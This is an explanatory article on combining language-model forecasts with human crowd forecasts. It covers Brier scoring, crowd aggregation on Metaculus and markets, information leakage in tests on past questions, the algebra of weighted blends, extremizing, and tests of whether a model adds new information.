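# Combining language-model forecasts with human crowd forecasts

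## Forecasting questions, crowd forecasts and language-model forecasters

People usually forecast events better as a crowd than alone, and researchers are now studying whether a language model can improve on the crowd. A language model, such as GPT-4, is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text. With the right prompt, it will also give a probability that an event will happen. A forecast computed from the crowd's forecast and the model's is called a blend. The simplest blend is the average of the two probabilities, though some blends give one more weight. Since 2024, several research groups have reported that a blend was more accurate than either the crowd or the model alone, while others have found no gain.

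Combining the two is attractive because adding a model's forecast to the crowd forecasts that websites already publish takes little effort. But researchers can easily mislead themselves about whether it helps. The model may have had access to the crowd's forecast, or even to the outcome, and a researcher can choose the weight that happened to work. Even a real improvement over the crowd may have an uninteresting explanation, for instance that the crowd was too cautious and any adjustment in the right direction would have helped.

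### A question and its score

A forecasting platform is a website that publishes questions about future events and collects people's probabilities for the answers. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reprints a question from the platform Metaculus: "Will Starship achieve liftoff before Monday, May 1st, 2023?" The question opened on April 17, 2023, the day SpaceX called off a launch of the rocket because of a frozen valve, and people could submit forecasts until April 30. The resolution criteria, the written rules that settle the answer, required Starship to leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59pm Eastern Time on April 30. It did so on April 20, and the question resolved Yes ten days early. The crowd forecast started at 0.725, fell to about 0.65 on April 18 and was 0.734 on the day of the launch.

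Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. The background text under a question is only context. If the criteria don't cover what happened, administrators annul the question and nobody gets a score for it.

The usual measure for the rest is the Brier score. A forecast f scores (f − o)², where the outcome o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and researchers report the average over many questions. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The Starship crowd's last forecast scores about 0.07.

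The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a more naive rule, under which your score is the probability you gave to the correct outcome, and higher is better. This rule rewards exaggeration, because someone who believes an event is 80% likely expects 0.68 points from reporting 80% and 0.8 from reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast f of an event with true probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p.

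The p(1 − p) term does not depend on the forecaster's skill, and it varies a lot between questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that someone who always states the correct base rate scores 0.25 on coin-toss questions and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. An average of 0.10 can therefore be excellent on one set of questions and poor on another, so Brier scores can only be used to compare forecasters who answered the same questions.

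### Crowd forecasts and market prices

Metaculus combines its users' probabilities into a single Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Halawi and colleagues give the weight of the t-th forecast, counting from the oldest, as e^√t. With 100 forecasts, the newest therefore has about 2.7 times the weight of the 81st and about 150 times the weight of the 25th.

Metaculus illustrates its Community Prediction with three invented forecasters, using plain medians without the recency weights. Alex says 80% and Bailey says 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. Cedar joins on the second day at 20%, which lowers the median to 60%. Bailey then withdraws, and it falls to 50%, halfway between Alex and Cedar. A median is useful because one outlying forecast cannot move it far. If Cedar had said 1% instead of 20%, the median of the three forecasts would still have been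 60%, while their mean would have dropped from 53% to 47%.

By default, the site leaves bots out of the aggregate, so the Community Prediction is meant to reflect only human forecasts. The site also hides it for a while after a question opens, to keep the first few forecasts from biasing later ones. After that, forecasters can see the Community Prediction before they make their own.

Other platforms aggregate forecasts differently. Good Judgment Open takes the mean of the most recent 40% of each person's forecasts, and INFER starts with a plain mean and later shifts weight towards people with good track records. It is surprisingly hard to gain much from more sophisticated methods. Halawi and colleagues cite an analysis in which all Metaculus forecasters together consistently outperformed the top 5, 10 or 30. Metaculus also used to compute a second forecast with a model that calibrated and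 weighted each user. On questions that resolved in 2021, this forecast scored 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction.

Prediction markets such as Polymarket instead derive a probability from trading. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, say $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. If a contract costs $0.60, a trader who believes the event has a 70% chance expects the contract to pay $0.70 on average, so she buys and pushes the price up, while a trader who believes the chance is 50% sells and pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read it as the market's probability.

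News can move that price within hours. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a market on whether the language model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. On June 27 Elon Musk announced that it would be released just after July 4, and the implied probability jumped to between 95% and 99%. Reading prices as probabilities is approximate, since it ignores transaction costs and margin requirements. Traders also have little reason to tie up 97 cents for months to earn three, so prices close to 0 or 1 may stay slightly off even when traders agree.

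Some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteer forecasters in the 2010s, called the top 2% of its volunteers each year "superforecasters", and the word now covers anyone with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. In the version of those data that Alur and colleagues use, the superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111 and the public's scored 0.145. The Bridgewater team reports that its system matched the superforecasters.

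### How a language model makes a forecast

A language model by itself has no news from after its training, so a language-model forecaster usually begins with a search. The system that Halawi and colleagues built in 2024 uses old models now, but its parts are still the standard ones:

1. GPT-4 receives the question and writes search queries. One prompt asks for queries directly. Another has the model break the question into sub-questions first, so that a search about an election covers campaign finance and the economy as well as the polls.
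2. The system sends the queries to two news services and collects up to ten articles per query from each. A cheaper model rates every article's relevance from 1 to 6 on the basis of its title and first 250 words, and the system throws out anything rated 3 or lower. The cheaper model then condenses what remains, and the 15 most relevant summaries go forward.
3. GPT-4 reads the summaries and reasons in writing. The best prompt has it restate the question, list reasons for No and for Yes with a strength for each, weigh them, and write down a first probability. It must then check whether that number is too confident or not confident enough, with an eye to how often such events happen, before it gives a final one.
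4. The system does this six times. Three forecasts come from GPT-4 with three different prompts, and three from a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had trained further on examples of good forecasting.
5. A trimmed mean turns the six numbers into one. The forecast furthest from the median loses half its weight, and the other five share what it lost.

Suppose the last step combines six forecasts of 0.20, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.75. Their plain mean is 0.60. The trimmed mean halves the weight of the outlier, 0.20, which raises the average to 0.64. In practice, the choice of averaging method makes little difference. On the questions that the researchers used to tune the system, the trimmed mean scored 0.1649, the plain mean 0.1656 and the six individual forecasts 0.1676 on average.

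Alur and colleagues changed two of these parts in 2025. First, several copies of the model search separately, and each can choose its next query based on the results of its last one. On ForecastBench questions, this improved the score from 0.123 without search to about 0.114, a bigger gain than fixed queries gave. Second, a supervisor, also a language model, reads all the written reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs extra searches to settle them. Having a model just read the forecasts and choose a final number did worse than a plain average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers.

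Their system ends with a statistical correction, because language models give probabilities that are too close to 0.5. An event with a true probability of 0.85 may get a forecast of 0.6. The correction is to extremize, which means to move each probability away from 0.5. One way is to multiply the log-odds of a forecast f, which is the logarithm of f/(1 − f), by a constant greater than 1. A constant of 2 moves 0.6 to 0.69 and 0.85 to 0.97.

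### Calibration

Hedging is a failure of calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Researchers measure calibration by collecting the questions on which a forecaster said, for example, roughly 70% and counting how many resolved Yes. The forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% did and the same holds at other probabilities.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal on whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who is more likely to win. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her calibration looks poor, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but her forecasts are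 more useful. She also has the better Brier score, where lower is better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first forecaster.

The distinction matters for blends. If a crowd is underconfident, a model that only restates the crowd's view with more confidence will improve the average, even though it adds no new information.

### Leakage in tests on past questions

The cleanest way to test a language-model forecaster is to collect its forecasts now and wait for the questions to resolve. This takes months or years, so most researchers test on past questions and try to withhold information from after the forecast date. Leakage occurs when such information reaches the model anyway. The two obvious sources are the model's training data and its search results, so a test needs a cut-off date for both.

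Tests should use only questions that opened after the model's training data ends, so that the model cannot have learned the answers in training. Halawi and colleagues tested on questions published from June 1, 2023, with models whose stated cut-offs were April 2023 or earlier, and they checked by hand that the models could not answer 20 questions about major events of that summer. A model may still know about events after its stated cut-off. Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o with an official cut-off of October 2023. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15. They concede that this could have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were discussing a visit in October. They advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off, or counting from the model's release date instead.

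Search is harder to control because date filters on Google and other search engines go by a page's supposed date, not by what is on the page now. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, audited such filters and found that they let through later information often enough to distort the scores. One of their test questions, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered results included a 2017 missile database whose editors had kept it up to date through 2023, and a 2016 article with a "related articles" box that mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by not mentioning an event. For example, a timeline of US-Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and contains no war shows that there was none by 2024.

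A stricter filter on pages would still not catch everything. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's virology institute, presumably because the search engine ranks old pages by what has since become important.

The choice of forecast dates can reveal the answer to a question. Halawi and colleagues simulate up to five forecasts per question, at growing intervals between the opening and closing dates. For the Starship question, their formula gives roughly April 18, 19, 21, 24 and 29, but only the first two count because the rocket flew on the 20th. A question about whether something will happen by a given date resolves early only when the answer is Yes, so fitting all five forecasts in before the 20th would hint at the answer.

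Karger and colleagues use only questions whose outcomes nobody knows yet. This prevents leaked outcomes, but a model could still look up the crowd's current forecast and copy it.

### What "beats both" has to mean

Blending helps only if the blend scores lower than the better of its two parts, which in most of this research is the crowd. Suppose the crowd scores 0.15, the model 0.18 and their blend 0.16. The blend beats the model and the average of the two scores, but the crowd alone does better.

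The combined forecast also has to do so on questions that weren't used to choose the weight. A weight of 0 on the model gives the crowd's forecast and a weight of 1 gives the model's, so the best weight in hindsight can never score worse than the better of the two. It will usually score slightly better by luck, even if the model adds only noise. Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their weighting, four parts crowd to one part model, on questions that had resolved before June 2023 and then applying it to questions that opened afterwards. A fixed half-and-half average is also a fair test if the researchers chose it in advance, because it has no weight to tune.

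Finally, both forecasts must date from the same moment. On April 18 the crowd forecast on the Starship question was near 0.65. A model that read the news on the morning of April 20 could have known about the new launch attempt. Blending its forecast with the crowd's from April 18 would have seemed to show the benefit of combining them, when the only difference was two days of news. Karger and colleagues guard against this with a common due date. Their human forecasters get the questions ten days before that date and the teams with language models get them one day before, but only the forecasts in place on the due date count, when people and models have the same news available.

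## Why an average of two forecasts can beat the better one

An average of two forecasts can beat the better one only over a set of questions, where the forecast that is better on one question may be worse on the next. It cannot do so on a single yes-or-no question. The outcome is 0 or 1 and both forecasts lie in between, so they err in the same direction and the average's error falls between theirs.

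Suppose the crowd gives two events probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the model gives them 0.4 and 0.8, and both events happen. Each forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.04 on one question and 0.36 on the other, for an average of 0.20. The average of their forecasts is 0.6 on both questions and scores 0.16, which is better because lower scores are better. The Brier score squares errors, so it penalizes two errors of 0.4 less than one of 0.2 and one of 0.6.

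### The blend identity

Let m be the model's forecast, c the crowd's, o the outcome and w the weight on the model. The blend is b = wm + (1 − w)c, and its error is the same weighted average of the two errors:

b − o = w(m − o) + (1 − w)(c − o)

Squaring both sides gives

(b − o)² = w²(m − o)² + (1 − w)²(c − o)² + 2w(1 − w)(m − o)(c − o)

The product in the last term depends on how far apart the two forecasts are. Since m − c is the difference between the two errors, 2(m − o)(c − o) equals (m − o)² + (c − o)² − (m − c)². Substituting this and collecting terms leaves

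(b − o)² = w(m − o)² + (1 − w)(c − o)² − w(1 − w)(m − c)²

Averaged over all questions, this becomes

blend score = w × model score + (1 − w) × crowd score − w(1 − w) × mean squared disagreement

where the mean squared disagreement, or just "disagreement" from here on, is the average of (m − c)². In the example with two events, the disagreement is 0.4² = 0.16. Equal weights subtract a quarter of it, which takes the score from 0.20 to 0.16.

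The identity holds exactly for any questions and outcomes, whether or not the forecasters are calibrated or independent. A blend therefore always scores better than the weighted average of the two forecasts' scores, unless the forecasts never differ. Because algebra guarantees this result, observing it in a study shows only that the forecasts sometimes differed.

The same algebra works for more than two forecasts. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses a version for a plain average of k forecasts, which subtracts (k − 1)/(2k) times the average disagreement between pairs from their average score. That fraction is 0.25 for two forecasts, 0.4 for five and 0.45 for ten, and it never reaches 0.5. This explains why, when Alur and colleagues ran their forecaster repeatedly on the same questions, the score improved sharply from one run to five but only modestly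 from five to fifteen. On ForecastBench, a single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.1140. That difference implies that two runs on the same question typically differed by about 10 percentage points.

### When the crowd is the better forecaster

When the crowd is more accurate than the model, the blend has to overcome an accuracy gap, which is the model's score minus the crowd's. Subtracting the crowd's score from both sides of the identity gives

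blend score − crowd score = w × [gap − (1 − w) × disagreement]

The bracket is negative, and the blend beats the crowd, when (1 − w) × disagreement is larger than the gap. With a very small w, the disagreement only has to be slightly larger than the gap. If it isn't larger, no positive weight on the model helps. Equal weights require a disagreement of more than twice the gap, while the weight of 0.2 that Halawi and colleagues chose in advance requires more than 1.25 times the gap.

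As a function of w, the blend score is a parabola, and its lowest point is at

best weight on the model = (disagreement − gap) / (2 × disagreement)

With this weight, the blend beats the crowd by (disagreement − gap)² / (4 × disagreement). Any other positive weight below twice the best one also beats the crowd, but by less. When the crowd scores better than the model, the best weight on the model is below one half.

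Suppose a crowd scores 0.16 and a model scores 0.19, a gap of 0.03. The table shows the blend's score at two levels of disagreement.

| Weight on the model | Disagreement 0.05 | Disagreement 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (crowd alone) | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 0.1 | 0.1585 | 0.1612 |
| 0.2 | 0.1580 | 0.1628 |
| 0.4 | 0.1600 | 0.1672 |
| 0.5 | 0.1625 | 0.1700 |
| 1 (model alone) | 0.1900 | 0.1900 |

A disagreement of 0.05 means that the two forecasts typically differ by about 22 percentage points. The best weight for the model is then 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, and the blend scores 0.158. Equal weights score 0.1625, which is worse than the crowd alone, so a researcher who tried only the simple average would wrongly conclude that the model could not improve the crowd's forecast. At a disagreement of 0.02, or about 14 points, giving the model any positive weight makes the forecast worse than the crowd's. The formula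 gives a best weight of −0.25, which would move the crowd's forecast away from the model's. If weights must be between 0 and 1, it is best to ignore the model.

In this example, even the best possible weight improves the crowd's score by only 0.002, just over 1%, although the two forecasters disagree a lot.

Disagreement helps only when the model tends to depart from the crowd in the direction of the outcome. Adding random noise to the model's forecasts raises the disagreement, but on average it raises the gap by the same amount, so the best weight on the model shrinks. Disagreement minus gap equals twice the average of (o − c)(m − c), and this product is positive whenever the model's forecast is on the same side of the crowd's as the outcome. A model that is less accurate than the crowd can therefore still improve the crowd's forecasts if its departures point towards the outcome often enough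 and by enough. The model may do this by adding new information or merely by making more extreme forecasts than an overly cautious crowd, and the identity cannot distinguish between the two.

### Equal weights and estimated weights

Combining forecasts in this way is a much older idea than language models. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and based the weights on each set's past errors. They concluded that the combination can have a lower mean squared error than either original set.

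The formula for the best weight needs the true gap and the true disagreement, but a researcher can only estimate these from questions that have already resolved. *Some Statistical Results in the Combination of Forecasts* (1973) questioned whether combining would improve forecasts much in practice, because estimated weights are so unreliable. Economists then repeatedly found that a plain average did better than more elaborate schemes. Clemen and Winkler (1986) already treated the plain average as the benchmark in their study of forecasts of US economic output from four large econometric models. Stock and Watson named the pattern the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

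The puzzle looks less strange once the cost of estimation is worked out. Using a weight other than the best one adds

disagreement × (weight − best weight)²

to the blend score. Close to the best weight this is tiny, so there is little to gain from getting the weight exactly right. Estimates, meanwhile, can be far off. If the questions are independent, and the blend's errors are about as large where the forecasters disagree as where they agree, then estimating one weight from n questions costs roughly the blend score divided by n. In the example with a disagreement of 0.05, a researcher with 100 resolved questions would estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.18, when the true best weight is 0.2. The expected cost on new questions is about 0.0016, which is most of the 0.002 that the model had to offer. With fewer than about 80 questions, she would do better on average to use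 the crowd alone. And on the 100 questions that she used for the estimate, her weight will on average look about 0.0016 *better* than the true best weight.

Equal weights avoid this loss. They work well when the best weight is close to one half, which depends mostly on the gap between the two forecasts' scores. In the example, equal weights score 0.0045 worse than the best weight, and an estimated weight does better than equal weights from about 35 questions on. If the model had scored 0.165 instead of 0.19, with the same crowd and the same disagreement, the best weight would be 0.45 and would score 0.1499, compared with 0.1500 for equal weights. An estimated weight would then need around 1,200 questions to beat equal weights on average.

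A plain average can beat estimated weights if the best weights are nearly equal, as Smith and Wallis showed in a 2009 analysis summarised in *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), they also found that the estimated weight is often further from the best weight than equal weights are. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) covers the extreme case in which the best weight is exactly one half, so estimating it can only add error. Even the largest possible gain from the best weights over equal ones is often too small to offset the estimation error, according to work by Elliott cited in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of this research.

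Most of that research is about economic forecasts, where the competing models are often about equally good and there may be many weights to estimate. A blend of one crowd and one model has a single weight, which is easier to estimate, but the crowd may be clearly more accurate, which makes equal weights worse. A small weight on the model, fixed in advance, is often safer then. Estimated weights also become outdated if the forecasters change. Economists worry about this when the economy changes, but it is a bigger problem here because developers replace language models every few months, and a weight that suited one model may not suit the next.

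### Why the average is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two different, calibrated forecasts is never calibrated. Such an average also lacks sharpness, so its probabilities stay too close to the middle. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) traces a similar result to Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera (1995).

The average of two calibrated forecasts can be too close to 1/2, as an example adapted from Neyman and Roughgarden shows. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two people each see a different flip and forecast whether the next one will be heads. Someone who saw heads should say 2/3, and someone who saw tails should say 1/3. Both people are perfectly calibrated. If both saw heads, their average is 2/3, but the right forecast after two heads is 3/4.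 If both saw tails, their average is 1/3, but the right forecast is 1/4. The average is correct, at 1/2, only when one saw heads and the other saw tails.

Each person reasonably discounts her own evidence because she has seen only one flip. The average keeps the full discount even though it combines evidence from two flips. Averaging still improves the expected Brier score from 0.222 for each person alone to 0.213, but someone who had seen both flips would score 0.208.

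The blend identity also determines how underconfident the average is. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, the slope is 1. For a blend of two calibrated forecasters, the slope is

1 + w(1 − w) × disagreement / variance of the blend's forecasts

A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so the blend's covariance with the outcome is the weighted average of the two forecasters' variances. The blend's own variance is smaller than this average by w(1 − w) × disagreement, because averaging cancels some of the movement in the two forecasts. The slope is the blend's covariance with the outcome divided by its variance, so it is above 1 whenever the forecasters disagree. The disagreement term therefore makes the blend underconfident as well as lowering its score. In the coin example the slope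 is 1.5, and moving the average 1.5 times as far from 1/2 turns 2/3 into 3/4.

Real forecasters are rarely calibrated, so the slope of a real blend may be higher or lower than it would be with calibrated forecasts. If both forecasts are overconfident, averaging may bring them closer to calibration. If the language model's probabilities are too close to 50%, the blend will be even more underconfident. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend correcting a linear average with a curve fitted to past outcomes.

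### Averaging log-odds and extremizing

A common alternative is to average the log-odds of the two forecasts instead of the probabilities, and then multiply the result by a factor d to extremize it:

log(b/(1 − b)) = d × [w × log(m/(1 − m)) + (1 − w) × log(c/(1 − c))]

With equal weights, a crowd forecast of 0.9 and a model forecast of 0.6 have a plain average of 0.75. Averaging their log-odds with d = 1 gives 0.79, because log-odds give more influence to forecasts near 0 or 1. This is useful if a forecaster who says 99% has good reasons, and harmful otherwise. With the crowd at 0.5 and the model at 0.99, the plain average is 0.745, but averaging log-odds gives 0.91. A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds and completely overrides the other forecast. The blend identity is exact only for plain averages, so its conditions on gap and disagreement are a rough guide for log-odds averages.

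The harder choice is d. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a factor that performs well even in the worst case, for someone who sees the forecasts but doesn't know how much the forecasters' information overlaps. They start from the plain average and move it away from the prior, which is the forecast that someone with no specific information would give:

extremized forecast = average + (d − 1) × (average − prior)

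For k forecasters, the factor they derive is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

The factor d is about 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of forecasters grows. It is a compromise, because if two forecasters have the same evidence, their average is already right and d should be 1, but if each has separate evidence that adds up, d should be 2. A model and a crowd that have read the same news are closer to the first case, so a large factor could easily make their blend overconfident.

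The researchers measure success as a share of the possible improvement over the prior, where 100% is the score of someone who has all the forecasters' information. With two forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 71%, and averaging and then applying a factor of 1.29 guarantees 76%. They prove that no method can guarantee more. In the coin example, averaging achieves 89%, or 98% with the factor.

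These guarantees require each new piece of information to be worth less the more one already knows, which is not always the case. Suppose two people each see a separate random bit, and the event happens if the bits differ. Each person can only forecast 50%, so no method of combining their forecasts can recover the answer, even though the two bits together determine it.

The factor also does not transfer directly to log-odds. Multiplying log-odds moves a forecast away from 50%, while Neyman and Roughgarden's method moves it away from the prior. Suppose 10% of questions of some type resolve Yes, and both forecasters say 20% on one of them because they have seen something that makes the event more likely than usual. Moving the forecast away from the 10% prior by a factor of 1.29 raises it to 23%, whereas multiplying its log-odds by 1.29 lowers it to 14%.

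Alur and colleagues nevertheless multiplied log-odds by √3, the factor from this paper, and it worked well on their data. Averaging the log-odds of the ten ForecastBench runs and multiplying by √3 scored 0.1085, compared with 0.1140 for the plain mean. Averaging the probabilities first and then multiplying the log-odds of the mean by √3 scored slightly better, at 0.1076. As with blend weights, estimating the correction from data did not clearly improve on a reasonable constant. An estimate from other questions in the same benchmark scored 0.1071, negligibly better than √3, and an estimate from Halawi and colleagues' older questions scored 0.1104, which is worse than √3.

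Extremizing makes every forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 worse. With a factor of √3, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.67 and one of 0.4 becomes 0.33. If the event happens, the first forecast's score improves from 0.16 to 0.11, and the second's worsens from 0.36 to 0.45. Extremizing helps overall only if the original forecasts were underconfident. Human crowds are often underconfident too. When Alur and colleagues applied the same correction to the superforecasters' median, the best factor in hindsight was 1.72. A fair test of an extremized blend therefore compares it with a crowd forecast that has been extremized in the same way.

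## How to tell new information from a repeated crowd forecast

When a blend beats the crowd on new questions, the natural conclusion is that the model knew something the crowd didn't. That may be true, but a blend can also win for less interesting reasons:

- Both forecasts contain random errors, and averaging cancels some of them.
- The crowd is overconfident, and a cautious model pulls its probabilities back towards the middle.
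- The model had later news than the crowd, or the outcome leaked to it.

A model that merely found the crowd's forecast and repeated it could score well by itself. But a blend of the two forecasts could not beat the crowd, because averaging two identical numbers gives the same number.

### Why a copy of the crowd earns no weight

Suppose a model takes the crowd's forecast c and adds random noise e, so that m = c + e. The noise is zero on average and unrelated to the crowd's error, c − o. The model's score is then

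average of (c − o + e)² = crowd score + average of e²

because the cross term averages out. The accuracy gap is therefore the average of e², and so is the disagreement. When the two are equal, the best weight on the model is zero. Any other weight w makes the blend worse than the crowd by w² times the average of e².

For example, if the crowd scores 0.150 and the noise is plus or minus 10 percentage points, the copy scores 0.160. An equal blend of the two scores 0.1525, which is worse than the crowd alone, even though the copy looks like a decent forecaster by its own score.

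Models look more accurate when they can see the crowd forecast. In tests by Alur and colleagues, a model without search improved from 0.116 to 0.103 when they gave it the market price, but the price alone scored better, at 0.096. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) calls the crowd forecast the most powerful single input for ForecastBench's market questions.

The algebra also covers models that differ from the crowd for reasons other than noise. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows that the best weight on the model is zero whenever its differences from the crowd are unrelated to the crowd's errors, however large they are. This holds on average over many questions, but in a small sample, about half of all noisy copies of the crowd forecast will have a positive best weight in hindsight.

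A model may also adjust its own estimate towards the crowd's forecast. If it always moves the estimate halfway, its forecasts differ from the crowd's by half as much, so the best weight on them doubles and the best blend stays the same. A consistent adjustment like this therefore doesn't harm the blend if researchers estimate the weight. If they instead fix the weight at 0.2 in advance, the model's own estimate effectively gets a weight of only 0.1.

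A model that copies a human forecast can still improve the blend in two cases. It may have copied a different crowd, such as a prediction market when the researchers are testing against Metaculus, or it may have copied an older forecast from the same crowd. For example, if one ill-judged trade has just moved a market's price, including yesterday's price will move the blend back in the right direction. These gains are real, but the information comes from people, not the model.

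### Gains from better calibration

Suppose a crowd gives a probability of 0.9 to many events, and 80% of them happen. Its Brier score is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.170. Now blend this crowd with a "model" that gives 0.5 for every question, with a weight of one quarter on the model. The blend is always 0.8 and scores 0.160, which is better than both the crowd and the model, which scores 0.25 alone, even though the model contains no information about the events.

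A cautious language model can have the same effect. Alur and colleagues found that models often give a probability of 0.95 even when the outcome is certain, to allow for unexpected events.

A model that copies the crowd's forecasts but exaggerates them can also improve the average. Suppose the crowd forecasts 0.7 for events that happen 80% of the time, and the model turns every 0.7 into 0.9. Each has a Brier score of 0.170, while their average scores 0.160. The model adds no new information, but its systematic exaggeration happens to correct the crowd's underconfidence, so it could not have improved the forecasts of a calibrated crowd.

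A model's caution could therefore explain a gain with some crowds but not others. The superforecasters' median forecast on ForecastBench was already too cautious, so combining it with a model that added only caution would have made it worse.

A simple control is to blend the crowd forecast with a constant, choosing the constant's weight in the same way as the model's. If blending in the model does no better, there is no reason to think the model adds information. A sensible constant is the share of earlier questions that resolved Yes, which can be far from one half. If the crowd is underconfident, though, the best weight on a constant is negative. A researcher who allows only positive weights will then find no gain from the constant, and may wrongly conclude that a model adds information when it only repeats the crowd's forecasts in more extreme form.

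It is better to recalibrate the crowd forecast first and see whether the model still helps. Tiwari and colleagues did this on 4,974 resolved questions. For 4,454, the existing forecast came from a market or forecasting platform, and for the other 520 it came from statistical models of things like economic data. They recalibrated these forecasts by rescaling and shifting their log-odds, fitting the adjustment only to questions that had already resolved at the time. They then combined the original forecasts with those of four language models, weighting each source differently, and recalibrated the result in a similar way.

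The recalibrated existing forecasts scored 0.0757 and the best single language model scored 0.0946. Combining them scored 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the recalibrated forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 4.9%. On the market and platform questions alone, the gain was 0.0023. A more flexible recalibration of the existing forecasts brought them only to 0.0756, so a poorly calibrated baseline probably doesn't explain the result. In a separate check on 1,173 later questions, the gain was again 0.0023, but the interval ran from −0.0004 to 0.0049, so that check was inconclusive.

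### Noise in the forecasts

Suppose the crowd and the model have read the same news and would give the same probability if neither made random errors, but each is off by 10 points in a random direction. These errors add 0.01 to each forecaster's score but only 0.005 to the score of their average, so the average beats both by 0.005, even though neither forecaster has evidence that the other lacks. That gain is twice what Tiwari and colleagues found.

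This is a real improvement, but it does not require a language model. Adding human forecasters would also reduce the noise, as would averaging the crowd's forecasts over several days if its opinion has not changed. A researcher can compare these alternatives with the model, or check whether the model's contribution shrinks as the crowd grows.

Tiwari and colleagues found that language models added less to forecasts from large crowds than to those from small ones. They sorted the market and platform questions into four equal groups by trading volume or number of participants. The combined weight on the language models averaged 0.20 in the group with the least participation and 0.03 in the group with the most. In a simpler test on later questions, the gain fell from 0.0020 to 0.0001, which was indistinguishable from zero. This pattern could arise because large crowds' forecasts are less noisy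 or because they already reflect the models' information.

### What "independent errors" should mean

Two forecasters' errors are almost never literally independent, though people often justify blending by saying they are. In the earlier example of a coin with an unknown chance of heads, two people each see a different flip and then forecast the next one. Their evidence is separate, but the correlation between their errors is 0.92.

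The reason is that both errors include the same luck. If p is the event's own chance, then

m − o = (m − p) + (p − o)

c − o = (c − p) + (p − o)

The last term is the same for both forecasters, because both look wrong when an unlikely event happens. In the coin example, this shared noise accounts for 0.167 of each person's score of 0.222.

Once the shared noise is removed, requiring the remaining errors, m − p and c − p, to be independent is still too strict. Neither person ever gives a probability above 2/3, so both forecasts are too low for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Over all coins, the correlation between these errors is 0.67.

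A better definition compares only events with the same chance of happening. Among those events, two forecasters have independent errors if knowing one's error doesn't help you predict the other's. The two people in the example satisfy this definition exactly, because separate flips of the same coin are independent. A model and a crowd don't satisfy it if they both rely on the same misleading news article.

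Researchers cannot check this directly, because they see whether an event happened but not how likely it was. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared forecasts from ten language models with prices on the exchange Kalshi, for 150 markets at five dates each. They measured how far each forecast was from the outcome, ignoring the direction of the error. The correlations between the models' errors and the market's ranged from 0.19 to 0.41, which they took as a sign that the errors only partly overlap.

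But the same measure is 0.25 for the two people with the coin, who share no evidence. We can therefore learn little from a correlation in this range about how much evidence a model and a market share. Random noise in bad forecasts can also lower the correlation. The model with the lowest correlation, Intellect-3, had a Brier score 53% higher than the market's. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts need to be accurate as well as differ in their errors. They averaged pairs of models but did not average a model with the market, so their results don't show whether doing so would have helped.

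Subtracting the crowd's error from the model's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. It is more useful to test whether this difference predicts the crowd's error on new questions.

### Regressing outcomes on both forecasts

Economists have a standard test for whether one forecast adds anything to another. They say that a forecast encompasses a rival if it already contains all the useful information in it. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, adapted the test to probabilities. For a crowd and a model, it means fitting

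o = a + b₁c + b₂m + error

to a set of resolved questions. The constant a and the slope b₁ let the regression recalibrate the crowd along a straight line, and b₂ shows whether the model still helps after that. If b₂ is zero, the crowd encompasses the model.

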